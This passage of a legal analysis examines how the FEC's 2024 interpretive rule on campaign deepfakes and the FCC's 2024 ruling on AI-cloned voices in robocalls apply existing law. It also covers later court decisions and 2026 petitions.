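An agency can also publish its interpretation of an old statute without accusing anyone of violating it or promising not to act against anyone. The FEC did this in September 2024, when it issued an interpretive rule on AI and the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation in federal campaigns. The ban grew out of the 1972 presidential election. According to Truthout, operatives for President Richard Nixon published documents they falsely attributed to Senator Edmund Muskie, a potential opponent. The FEC had to consider whether a deepfake of a candidate is the same kind of fraud.

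### Two petitions and a compromise

The advocacy group Public Citizen submitted a *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) to the FEC on May 16, 2023. The group asserted that a candidate who circulates a deepfake of an opponent breaks existing law, and it asked the FEC to confirm this in a regulation or guidance.

The FEC normally invites comments on a petition before deciding whether to write a rule. On June 22 the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to invite them, according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads*. The vote followed party lines, but commissioners from both parties doubted the FEC's authority. Allen Dickerson, a Republican, argued that the FEC could act only against someone who pretends to be another candidate's agent or who raises money by falsely claiming to work for a campaign. Dara Lindenbaum, the Democratic chairwoman, was skeptical that the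 FEC had jurisdiction but voted to take comments, hoping they would offer ideas for the FEC or Congress.

Some commissioners had also objected that the group did not identify the regulation it wanted to change. Public Citizen's second petition, of July 13, named the regulation and proposed an addition to it. Under the addition, a candidate would break the ban by misrepresenting an opponent through "deliberately false AI-generated content," unless the ad clearly disclosed that AI had generated the content and that the events were not real. This time the commissioners voted unanimously to publish the petition, and the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023) set an October 16 deadline for comments.

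The FEC received more than 2,000 public comments. According to the Congressional Research Service, 52 members of Congress jointly asked the agency to apply the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to campaign ads made with generative AI and to require disclaimers on them. The Republican National Committee argued that the ban covers impersonation, not deception in general.

In August 2024 the three Republican commissioners offered the first draft answer, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, 2024). They proposed to deny the petition, mainly on the ground that the FEC lacked the authority to write the rule. A month later Dickerson and Trainor joined the Democrats Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard in sponsoring *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. 30124* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024), which proposed to confirm that the ban applies whatever technology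 a person uses. The four sponsors had enough votes to pass it.

Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, report that the commissioners first voted 3–1 against writing a new regulation on September 19, with two abstentions. That was one vote short of the four the FEC needs to act. The commissioners then voted 5–1 for a notice closing the petition and, by the same margin, for the interpretive rule. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) also gives the 5–1 count and identifies Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, as the only member opposed. The FEC published both documents on September 26, 40 days before the presidential election.

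In its final notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the FEC called the statute "technology neutral" and wrote that it would apply the ban to particular technologies case by case. It did not repeat the Republicans' claim that the agency lacked authority. The August draft had also described ads that fabricate an opponent's statements as generally lawful if they carry a proper disclaimer. That sentence now appears only in Cooksey's separate statement. Five commissioners could agree on the two documents because neither resolves the question that had divided them.

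### What the statute bans

The ban is section 30124 of Title 52 of the U.S. Code, and it has two main clauses.

Clause (a) applies only to federal candidates and their employees and agents. They may not "fraudulently misrepresent" themselves, or a committee they control, as speaking, writing or acting "for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that is damaging to that candidate or party. In 2002 the FEC explained that damaging communications are those intended to suppress votes for the candidate or party the sender falsely claims to represent.

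Clause (b), which Congress added in 2002, applies to everyone. It bans the same pretense when its purpose is to solicit contributions or donations, and the FEC does not have to show any damage. Under both clauses, a person who knowingly joins a scheme to break the ban is also liable.

Four ads show how these limits work. In each, AI has produced a convincing imitation of a candidate.

| Ad | Clause (a) | Clause (b) | Result |
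|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate runs a fake speech by an opponent, with a line stating who paid for it | Covers the sponsor, who does not pretend to be the opponent | No request for money | Probably lawful, though Public Citizen disagrees |
| The candidate posts the same clip from an account that looks like the opponent's | Meets every requirement | No request for money | Banned |
| A super PAC runs the clip | Does not cover super PACs | No request for money | Outside the ban |
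| A stranger uses a candidate's cloned voice to ask for donations to the campaign | Does not cover strangers | Covers anyone | Banned |

Openly sponsored ads are the common case in 2026. For example, the Senate campaign of Representative Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, made a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff appearing to describe a vote, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026). The FEC's earlier decisions on openly sponsored ads, all made before anyone used AI for them, favor the sponsor. Cooksey collected several of them in the *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*. In 1993 the FEC found no fraud of the required type in a satirical Republican mailer that attributed false statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real sender. In 2014 it concluded that a website attacking a candidate named Aanestad would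 have had to pass itself off as Aanestad's own to count as such fraud.

The clip on the fake account resembles the clearest violation that Cooksey describes. In a 2000 House race in California, the campaign of Republican Gloria Matta Tuchman mailed a letter criticizing her Democratic opponent under the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. Only very small print on the envelope's back flap identified the real sender. The FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. A cloned voice on a fake account would serve the same purpose as the letterhead.

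Clause (a) covers only candidates and their agents, so it does not apply to a super PAC, which can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate its ads with a candidate. It would not apply even if the super PAC posted the clip under the opponent's name, which the clause forbids candidates to do. The same wording seems to leave out national party committees unless they act as a candidate's agent. That matters because the Senate Republicans' campaign committee has been one of the best-known makers of deepfakes, including one of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas.

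Courts are likely to be less sympathetic to anyone who clones a candidate's voice to collect money. In *FEC v. Novacek* (2010), a federal judge in Texas ruled against the founder of the Republican Victory Committee, who had raised nearly $50,000 by falsely presenting it as an official representative of the Republican Party. A cloned voice would make such a scheme more convincing without changing the legal analysis. But clause (b) is about whom the fundraiser claims to represent, so a group that asks for money in its own name and then spends it all on its organizers would not violate it, whether or not AI wrote the appeal.

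The phrase "technology neutral" does not change any result in the table. In the FEC's interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), the commissioners wrote that the legal question is whether a person fraudulently claims to act for another candidate or party. They listed forged signatures, altered documents and false statements alongside AI as possible means. A campaign therefore cannot defend a forgery by saying that software made it. By the same logic, if section 30124 does not ban an openly sponsored ad with a doctored photograph, it does not ban the same ad with a deepfake. Cooksey recalled a doctored photograph from 1950, when the staff of Senator Joseph McCarthy circulated a composite that seemed to show Senator Millard Tydings in conversation with a former leader of the American Communist Party.

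### Does a deepfake speak "for" its target?

Public Citizen's case that openly sponsored deepfakes are illegal depends mostly on the word "for." In its *Comment to FEC*, the group reasoned that a campaign that puts words in an opponent's mouth fraudulently speaks for that opponent, even if the ad states who paid for it. If Candidate Jones posts a realistic video of Candidate Smith claiming that the sun revolves around the earth, viewers may know that Jones posted it and still think that Smith is talking. A prominent label stating that AI made the video would cure the fraud by preventing that mistake. An obvious parody would not be fraud even without a label.

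Public Citizen also applied the factors that Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner, set out in 2018. Goodman looked for a false claim about who is speaking, a missing or contradicted disclaimer, a message that a reasonable person would believe, and an intent to deceive. He considered a proper disclaimer strong evidence against fraud, but thought the rest of the message could override it. Public Citizen argued that a realistic deepfake does override it, because the video contradicts the disclaimer about who is speaking.

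The main obstacle is the wording of clause (a), which forbids a candidate to misrepresent "himself" or a committee he controls. A candidate who openly sponsors a deepfake ad about an opponent misrepresents the opponent, not himself. The section's title, which refers to misrepresentation "of campaign authority," supports the same reading.

The FEC's 2002 explanation, which Cooksey cites in a footnote, gives Public Citizen some support. Its example of a violation is a candidate who distributes letters with damaging statements and fraudulently attributes them to an opponent. A deepfake does much the same thing with a face and a voice. However, the FEC did not specify whether the candidate in its example sends the letters openly or secretly, which is the point in dispute. The 1993 decision does not settle it either, because readers of a satirical mailer presumably understood that the quotations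 were invented. Cooksey describes no case in which a named sponsor passed off a realistic recording as genuine.

A judge would probably still choose the narrow reading, because it fits the word "himself" better and the FEC has followed it for decades. But the case for that reading is weaker than the Republicans' August draft suggested.

Cooksey also refused to write a regulation because Congress was considering several bills on deceptive AI in campaigns, which he thought it would not need if the FEC already had the power. But the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, for instance, would have applied to any person, so it would have been necessary even if Public Citizen was right about candidates. Cooksey added that the FEC lacked technical expertise, that campaigns had made little use of AI, and that concerns about it remained mostly theoretical. The last two points were reasonable in 2024,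 but the surge in AI ads in 2026 has made them outdated, though it doesn't affect whether the FEC has the authority to regulate them.

Cooksey also argued that a ban on deceptive AI ads would restrict political speech because of its content, and that courts would probably strike it down. Public Citizen replied that the Constitution does not protect fraud and that its proposal would spare parody and clearly labeled fakes. Later rulings partly support both sides. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), courts have overturned state deepfake laws in California and Hawaii for failing to exempt satire. These rulings suggest that a federal rule would need the exemption Public Citizen offered.

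The Institute for Free Speech (2024), a nonprofit that opposed the petition, thought the petitioner was really asking the FEC to police defamation. Someone falsely shown taking a bribe in a video can sue for the harm to their reputation. Candidates who object to a false ad usually send the sponsor and the broadcaster a cease-and-desist letter, and some go to court. A candidate might be able to meet the high standard of proof for public figures, because a person who fabricates a video knows it is false. The institute fairly describes the existing legal remedy, but a lawsuit is unlikely to end before the election.

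The institute also objected that "damaging" is too vague a test once the FEC separates it from impersonation. It asked how the FEC could decide whether a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, had damaged him by misstating his positions. The example is weak because a supportive super PAC released the chatbot, and clause (a) does not cover super PACs under any reading. The institute's objection about parody was stronger. In an earlier matter, commissioners and the FEC's lawyers could not agree on whether the musician Kid Rock's apparent Senate campaign was a joke to promote concerts.

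The Democrats who had sponsored the interpretive rule called it a "small piece of the puzzle" and hoped that Congress would do more (Lindenbaum and Broussard, 2024, *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*). They also thought that it provided clarity at a critical time, and they presented their work with Dickerson and Trainor as a model of bipartisan cooperation.

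Weintraub, the one dissenter, thought the FEC could have written a regulation before the election if it had moved faster. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024), the FEC could have explained how to recognize fraudulent misrepresentation, what a disclaimer accomplishes, and whether a deepfake must be deliberately deceptive. In Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, accused the FEC of preparing to "punt."

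Weintraub was right that the rule gave no new clarity to a campaign planning an openly sponsored deepfake. But the compromise kept the FEC from adopting the August draft, which would have made it the commission's position that such ads were lawful. A later commission can still adopt Public Citizen's reading if four members agree.

### A rule that binds nobody

The FEC wrote that its interpretive rule "does not bind the Commission or any members of the general public" and neither creates nor removes rights or duties. This language keeps the rule within the exemption from notice-and-comment requirements. The public had commented on the petition but had only nine days to read the rule before the commissioners voted.

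Because the rule is not legally binding, the FEC cannot charge a campaign with breaking it. The FEC would have to prove a violation of section 30124 itself, and the campaign could argue that the agency had misread the statute. Later commissioners could change the agency's reading without asking for public comments, although a court would expect them to explain the change.

The rule also gives campaigns no protection because, unlike an advisory opinion, it does not approve particular conduct that they could copy. A campaign that wants assurance about a cloned voice has to ask for an advisory opinion, which the FEC cannot issue without a quorum.

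The FEC called the document an interpretive rule, but it also wrote that the rule "announces the general course of action that the Commission intends to follow." Agencies usually use that kind of language in policy statements. The distinction makes little practical difference here, since neither interpretive rules nor policy statements require public comment or create duties.

The rule does serve as a warning. A campaign that sends out a forged message with an opponent's cloned voice can hardly claim it thought the ban applied only to paper. This could lead to higher penalties, because federal election law sets them higher for knowing and willful violations.

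### Why a copied regulation earns no deference

The FEC interpreted both the statute and its own regulation on fraudulent misrepresentation. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes, but it did not overrule *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), under which courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation. If a future commission decided that openly sponsored deepfakes are illegal, its lawyers might argue that it was interpreting the regulation and ask a judge to defer.

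The Supreme Court rejected a similar request in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). The attorney general had issued an interpretive rule under which a doctor who prescribed drugs to help a patient die, as Oregon law allowed, was not acting for a "legitimate medical purpose." Those words came from a 1971 regulation, and the government asked the Court to defer to its reading of them. The Court refused, holding that the regulation did little more than restate the statute and that the question was therefore what the statute meant.

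Lawyers call this the anti-parroting canon, and *The Anti-Parroting Canon* (2011) traces it to the *Gonzales* decision. Without it, an agency could copy a statute into its regulations and receive deference for interpreting the copy that it could not get for interpreting the statute itself. Agencies have more reason to try this now that courts no longer defer to their interpretations of statutes.

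Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Gonzales v. Oregon*, doubted that there was any exception for regulations that repeat the statute, since the unanimous *Auer* decision had given broadly written regulations as much respect as narrow ones. His objection has some force, because it can be hard to tell whether a regulation adds enough to the statute to be more than a copy.

That difficulty does not arise with the FEC, because its regulation changes a few words of clause (a), such as "himself" to "the person," and the FEC wrote in its 2024 notice that the regulation "essentially mirrors the statutory text." A judge would therefore look for the best reading of the statute itself.

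The FEC would probably also fail the stricter test from *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which the Supreme Court kept *Auer* but limited it. According to Midpage's summary of the case, a judge must first use all the ordinary tools of interpretation and find the regulation genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, and the judge must decide independently whether it deserves controlling weight. To deserve it, the reading has to be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment.

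The FEC has no official position on openly sponsored deepfakes for a judge to defer to. Former chairman Cooksey's statement gives the views of one commissioner. If a later commission adopted a position, an opponent could quote his claim that the agency lacks the expertise to regulate AI-generated ads.

The FEC could avoid the limit in *Gonzales* by adopting a regulation that does more than repeat the statute. If it had accepted Public Citizen's proposal, for example, it could have asked courts to defer to its interpretation of "clear and conspicuous disclosure." But a judge would still have decided whether section 30124 permitted the regulation.

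Even this limited deference may not last. *Stare Decisis and Administrability* (2025) recounts that the justices in *Kisor* split 5–4 on whether to overrule *Auer*. Squitieri's *Auer after Loper Bright* describes one reading of *Loper Bright* under which *Auer* is already bad law, because a judge who defers to an agency is not exercising independent judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the Supreme Court to overrule both *Auer* and *Kisor* in its *Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States*.

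The rule can therefore receive only Skidmore respect, which depends on how persuasive a judge finds the agency's reasoning. The rule is about a page long and mostly makes the easy point that using AI does not excuse a violation. On the harder question of how broadly to read the statute, a judge would find more reasoning in the FEC's older enforcement decisions, which have been fairly consistent and favor the narrow reading.

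### The rule since 2024

The FEC does not appear to have used the rule in any public case. It had about seven months to do so before it lost its quorum. It also keeps complaints confidential until it closes them, so one about a deepfake could be pending.

Candidates have turned to the remedies the Institute for Free Speech described. Walker reported that in late September 2026, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a letter demanding an end to the AI-generated videos of Cooke. Van Orden answered with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist." As a federal candidate, Van Orden falls within clause (a). But the posts came from Van Orden's own account, so a complaint would have depended on Public Citizen's reading of the word "for."

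In Texas, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint under the state's deepfake law over ads by the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. She could not have used clause (a), which covers only candidates for federal office.

Parties still invoke the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation in disputes that have nothing to do with AI. The Washington Examiner's *NRSC refers challenger Dan Sullivan to FEC over campaign 'scheme'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee asked the FEC to investigate Dan J. Sullivan, a Senate candidate in Alaska who shares a name with the incumbent, Senator Dan Sullivan, alleging that the newcomer was trying to mislead voters. According to a news story on the blog Presumptuous Politics, *NRSC Seeks FEC Probe Into Alaska Senate Scheme* (2026), the complaint rests on that ban. It would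 be an awkward test of the law because the accused candidate was using his own name.

Federal law already bars a campaign from passing off a deepfake as its opponent's own message, so Wiley's election lawyers were too broad when they advised clients in June 2026 that the law "does not yet regulate" deepfake ads. Their description is fair for most makers of political ads, however. Common Dreams reported that Public Citizen was still asking the FEC in 2026 to treat deceptive deepfakes as fraudulent misrepresentation. The group had made essentially the same request three years earlier. The AI Ads Act, a July 2026 bill, would add a reference to AI to clause (a) but still leave super PACs outside it.

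## Issuing a declaratory ruling: the FCC on cloned voices

The FCC declared that robocall law covers cloned voices 12 weeks after it raised the question, while the FEC took 16 months to answer Public Citizen and left the disputed question open. The FCC's question was easier because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls according to how the caller makes them, so the agency did not have to decide whether a call was deceptive or whom the caller claimed to represent.

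On November 16, 2023, the FCC released a notice of inquiry, which agencies use to gather information before proposing rules. The FCC asked how AI was changing automated calls and texts, and wrote that voice cloning seemed to fall within the existing limits. In January 2024, 26 state attorneys general urged the agency to treat any AI technology that generates a human voice as an "artificial voice."

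On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The FCC adopted its declaratory ruling on February 2, by a unanimous vote (Troutman Pepper Locke, *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*), and released it on February 8. It could move that fast because it already had public comments from its inquiry. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (FCC, 2024), mentions the New Hampshire calls only in a footnote.

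### How the FCC read the phrase

The 1991 Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but does not define either term. The FCC concluded that a cloned voice is "artificial" because no person is speaking the words, and that software playing stored clips uses a "prerecorded" voice. Callers therefore need consent to use either kind of AI call.

For support, the FCC cited *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), in which a federal appeals court described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence." This remark carries limited legal weight because it was not necessary to the decision. *Trim* was about text messages, which the court held contain no voice.

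The FCC also relied on Congress's finding in the 1991 Act that people consider automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, regardless of their content or who makes them. The commissioners accepted that some AI calls are neither deceptive nor annoying, but reasoned that the Act leaves that judgment to the recipient, who can give or refuse consent.

The most likely objection was that an AI agent able to hold a conversation is equivalent to a live agent, whose calls don't need this kind of consent. The FCC had rejected a similar argument in 2020, in a ruling on soundboard software, which lets a human agent listen to the call and reply by clicking on recorded clips. The FCC decided that the agent's presence did not change the fact that the caller had started the call with a recorded voice. If consent is required even when a person chooses every reply, it is hard to see why it would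 not be required when no human agent is on the line.

The ruling is less clear about a live agent who speaks through software that changes the voice, for example to soften an accent. A person is speaking, which suggests the Act does not apply. But the FCC described voice cloning as artificially simulating a human voice, which could cover an agent who sounds like someone else. The FCC later proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to make calls, which suggests it thinks the Act can apply even when a person chooses every word.

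### What callers have to do

Robocalls that use AI-generated voices are illegal unless the caller has consent, as Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, said in a statement attached to the ruling. Many reports said instead that the FCC had banned AI robocalls, and the agency encouraged the mistake with a press release announcing that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) pointed out that the FCC had not banned the use of AI, but Swenson still described the calls as "outlawed" in an October 2026 Associated Press article.

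AI calls now have the same legal status as other automated calls, many of which are lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* gives the examples of school closures and reminders of medical appointments. A caller who uses an AI voice has three main duties:

- **Consent.** The person called must have expressly agreed beforehand, and FCC rules require the agreement to be in writing if the call contains advertising or telemarketing.
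- **Identification.** The message must begin by stating who is responsible for the call.
- **Opting out.** A message with advertising or telemarketing must offer an automated way to stop further calls.

Emergency calls need no consent, and the FCC's earlier exemptions still apply. The results vary a good deal with the kind of call.

| Call in an AI voice | Consent the caller needs |
|---|---|
| A store advertises a sale | Express written consent |
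| A campaign asks for votes on a cell phone | Express consent, which may be oral |
| The same campaign calls a home landline | None for up to three calls in 30 days, with a way to opt out |
| An AI agent answers a customer who phones a store | None, because the Act limits only the calls that a business makes |

The Act does not prohibit deception as such. A candidate needs consent to call cell phones with an accurate message in a clone of the candidate's own voice, but a voter who agreed to a campaign's automated calls has no claim under the consent rule if one of them imitates an opponent. The identification rule and other laws may still apply. The consent rule does cover super PACs and people unconnected to a campaign, whom the election law's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation mostly does not cover.

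The ruling also says nothing about a human caller who reads a script that AI wrote.

### Why it took effect at once

The FCC made the ruling effective on release, avoiding the delays of a legislative rule by "confirming" what the Act already meant. Most parties agreed that the FCC had not changed or expanded its rules, according to *FCC* (2024), by the law firm Cooley. But *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described the ruling as "expanding" the restrictions.

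The difference matters because an agency cannot use an interpretation to create a duty. The FCC's ruling stays within that limit fairly easily, since the consent requirement comes from the Act, and the identification and opt-out duties come from regulations the FCC had already adopted. The FCC had also asked for comments on this question in its inquiry, and no commenter opposed its conclusions.

But because the FCC claimed only to confirm existing law, its reading implies that a company that used a conversational AI agent to call people without consent in 2023 was already breaking the law. If the FCC tried to fine the company, it could argue that it lacked fair notice. That argument would help less against the people it called, who can claim the basic $500 per call even from a caller who made an honest mistake.

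The FCC's ruling did not require callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. Its regulations require callers to identify themselves but not to say whether a voice is artificial, so the FCC could not have created that duty by interpreting them. It proposed the requirement six months later in a separate notice-and-comment rulemaking.

Duties that come from older regulations also disappear if the FCC repeals them. In October 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) criticized an FCC proposal to drop the automated opt-out requirement for telemarketing calls with artificial or prerecorded voices. Adopting the proposal would free AI callers from the requirement too, although the 2024 ruling would remain in force.

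### The penalties over the New Hampshire calls

The political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the fake Biden calls. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which prohibits sending misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The fine was for the caller ID, not the artificial voice. The calls appeared to come from the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping with a write-in campaign for Biden.

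Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put the calls on the network, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million and follow a compliance plan. Phone companies must digitally sign many calls to show how confident they are that the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. The FCC alleged that Lingo had signed Kramer's calls with the highest level of confidence without properly checking that he was entitled to use the number.

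Neither penalty tested the FCC's reading of "artificial." The FCC did not need that reading, because the Biden message was a recording and so was "prerecorded" however the voice was produced. The FCC had already used the 1991 Act against such calls in 2023, when it fined Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman about $5.1 million for recorded calls in 2020 that falsely warned voters, many in majority-Black areas, that voting by mail could lead to arrest or debt collection. The 2024 ruling matters most for software that composes its side of a conversation during the call.

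The caller ID law also had practical advantages. The FCC did not have to separate calls to cell phones from calls to landlines, where noncommercial recorded calls usually need no consent, or show that each voter had not consented to the call.

Kramer claimed he made the calls to warn about the dangers of AI, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression charges in June 2025. Later that year, in a suit he did not defend, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. Kramer has refused to pay the FCC's fine, which the agency cannot collect by itself. The Justice Department would have to sue, and Kramer would then be entitled to a new trial on the facts and the law.

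### Trial judges no longer have to follow the FCC

When the FCC issued its ruling, many trial judges would have treated it as binding. The Hobbs Act gives appeals courts exclusive power to "determine the validity" of FCC orders, and challengers have 60 days to file. Several appeals courts had concluded that a trial judge in a later lawsuit had to accept the FCC's interpretation, even if it was wrong. Nobody appears to have challenged the cloned-voice ruling in that time, so under that approach it would have been too late by mid-April 2024 to contest the FCC's interpretation in court.

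The Supreme Court rejected the approach in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued the health care company McKesson under the 1991 Act for faxing advertisements without permission. Some of the recipients used online services that deliver faxes as electronic files. While the case was pending, an FCC bureau ruled that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine" under the Act. The trial judge considered that ruling binding and threw out the claims based on online faxes.

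The justices reversed, six to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the Hobbs Act controls suits asking a court to declare an FCC order valid or invalid, but does not stop a party to an ordinary lawsuit from arguing that the FCC misread the statute. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the trial judge must interpret the statute independently, with appropriate respect for the agency's view.

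Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the text of the Hobbs Act required the opposite result. In her view, a judge who refuses to apply an FCC order because it misreads the law has determined that the order is invalid, which Congress reserved to the appeals courts. Her reading gives more effect to the word "exclusive" in the Act, but the majority's reading keeps a company from being bound by an order it had no reason to challenge in time, perhaps because the company did not yet exist.

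After *McLaughlin*, a lenient FCC interpretation is as open to challenge as a strict one, so the decision does not favor callers as a class. In that case, the plaintiff contested an FCC reading that had protected the company that sent the faxes.

Some trial judges soon used their new freedom to disagree with the FCC. The agency has treated text messages as calls since 2003, but in July 2025 a federal judge in Illinois held in *Jones v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a "telephone call" under the section that lets people sue over violations of the do-not-call rules. Other judges have continued to agree with the FCC, so a company's liability for the same texts can depend on where someone sues it.

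The FCC has adapted the way it explains its decisions. *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order prepared for a meeting on September 30, proposes to let companies treat a request to stop one type of informational robocall as covering only that type. The agency defends the proposal as following from "the better reading of the TCPA," which it would have to convince a judge is correct.

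### Would the ruling survive?

If a company uses an AI agent to call cell phones without consent and a recipient sues, the company can now ask the judge to ignore the FCC's ruling and decide what "artificial" meant in 1991.

The company's best evidence would probably be the Act's legislative history. In 1991, a Senate committee considering the bill complained that automated calls could interact with people only in preprogrammed ways. A modern agent can answer unexpected questions, detect irritation and end the call when asked. The company could argue that Congress was restricting machines that could not respond to what people said, and that its product does not cause that problem.

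But Congress did not write that distinction into the statute. It restricted artificial voices, and a voice generated by software is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, however well it responds. Congress also gave the FCC express power to make exemptions, which is a more natural way to allow a useful new product than reading "artificial" narrowly.

The company would have a slightly better argument if it had called landlines. For calls to homes, the Act restricts the use of an artificial or prerecorded voice "to deliver a message," a phrase the cell phone provision lacks. A company could contend that an agent holding an open-ended conversation is not delivering a message, but a judge might well answer that a sales agent has a message to deliver even if it also takes questions.

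The FCC's ruling would add only modest support under *Skidmore*. It is consistent with the 2020 soundboard ruling, which helps, but the FCC's ruling is short, and the commissioners never had to answer a serious opponent. On balance, the FCC's reading should survive because of the statute's wording, and a judge who had never seen the ruling would probably reach the same result. The outcome is in doubt when a person speaks through software, because the FCC's explanation supports either answer.

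Since 2025, no federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a conversational AI agent uses an artificial voice. The judgment against Kramer offers little guidance on this question, because Kramer did not contest the suit and the calls played recordings.

Courts have weakened one of the duties the FCC attached to AI calls. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that the Act's phrase "prior express consent" covers oral as well as written consent, even for telemarketing. In those states, a person suing over an AI sales call can no longer win just by showing that the consent was not in writing, even though the FCC's regulation requires written consent.

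### The proposal to define and label AI calls

In August 2024 the FCC proposed its first rules specifically for AI calls. The proposed rule, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on September 10 under the same title as the February ruling.

The FCC proposed a broad definition of an AI-generated call, covering any call in which software uses computational technology or machine learning, including predictive algorithms and large language models, to produce a text or an "artificial or prerecorded voice." When asking for consent, callers would have to say that it covers AI-generated calls and texts, and they would have to disclose the AI voice at the start of each call. According to the National Law Review, the FCC also asked whether callers should need a separate consent for AI calls, in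 addition to the consent they already need. The proposal also left open whether consent given before the rule would remain valid.

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) called the proposal overly broad and warned of heavy compliance costs for campaigns. The complaint about breadth has some merit, because the word "text" and the reference to predictive algorithms might cover a message that a volunteer typed with autocomplete. The definition also covers "prerecorded" voices, so a badly drafted final rule could require AI disclosures on calls that play an ordinary human recording. A definition limited to software-generated voices would avoid both problems and match the language of the Act.

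A court decision has since made the consent part of the proposal harder to defend. In December 2023 the FCC had tried to stop comparison websites for products such as insurance or loans from collecting a single consent on behalf of hundreds of companies. Under its "one-to-one" rule, consumers had to agree to telemarketing robocalls from each seller separately, and the calls had to be logically and topically related to the website where they had agreed.

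A trade group for insurance marketers sued, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, struck down the rule in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC* on January 24, 2025, three days before it was to take effect. Congress had required "prior express consent" without defining it, so the court gave the phrase its ordinary legal meaning. Under that meaning, the court reasoned, a person can clearly agree to hear from several companies at once, or about a subject unrelated to the website. The FCC's power to "implement" the Act did not allow it to treat that agreement as no consent.

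By the same reasoning, a person who agrees to a company's automated calls has probably consented to calls in an AI voice, since the FCC itself maintains that AI voices are a kind of artificial voice. A rule requiring the agreement to mention AI would look much like the one-to-one rule. The FCC could reply that people cannot expressly consent to something they don't know about, but that is hard to reconcile with its position that the 1991 wording has always covered AI voices.

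Requiring a disclosure at the start of each call is easier to defend legally, because it does not change the meaning of consent and the FCC can base it on its separate power to set technical and procedural standards for artificial-voice messages. If the FCC took up the subject again, it could keep the disclosure and drop the special consent requirement.

The FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal. The agency's summary of its September 2026 draft order on robocalls did not list AI disclosure among the changes. For now, the FCC's rules do not require callers who lawfully use an AI voice to disclose that the voice is AI.

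### The 2026 request to free political calls

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that spends heavily on elections, asked the FCC to let callers make noncommercial political calls to cell phones without consent, using artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI-generated ones. The change would apply to all political callers. The group wanted to use AI to reach voters before the midterms, including in more languages, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

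Club for Growth accepted the FCC's 2024 ruling that AI voices fall under the Act. It requested a waiver of the FCC's regulation and an exemption from the Act itself, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). It needed the exemption because an agency can waive its own regulation but not a requirement that Congress wrote. Congress allowed the FCC to exempt calls to cell phones, by rule or order, if the calls cost the recipient nothing and the exemption includes whatever conditions the FCC considers necessary to protect privacy.

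The group proposed the conditions that already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to landlines: no more than three calls in 30 days, an automated way to opt out, and a do-not-call list. It cited the FCC's exemption for calls about package deliveries as a precedent. According to Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026), the group's president, David McIntosh, argued that political speech, which the First Amendment protects, deserved the same treatment as wireless calls about deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments.

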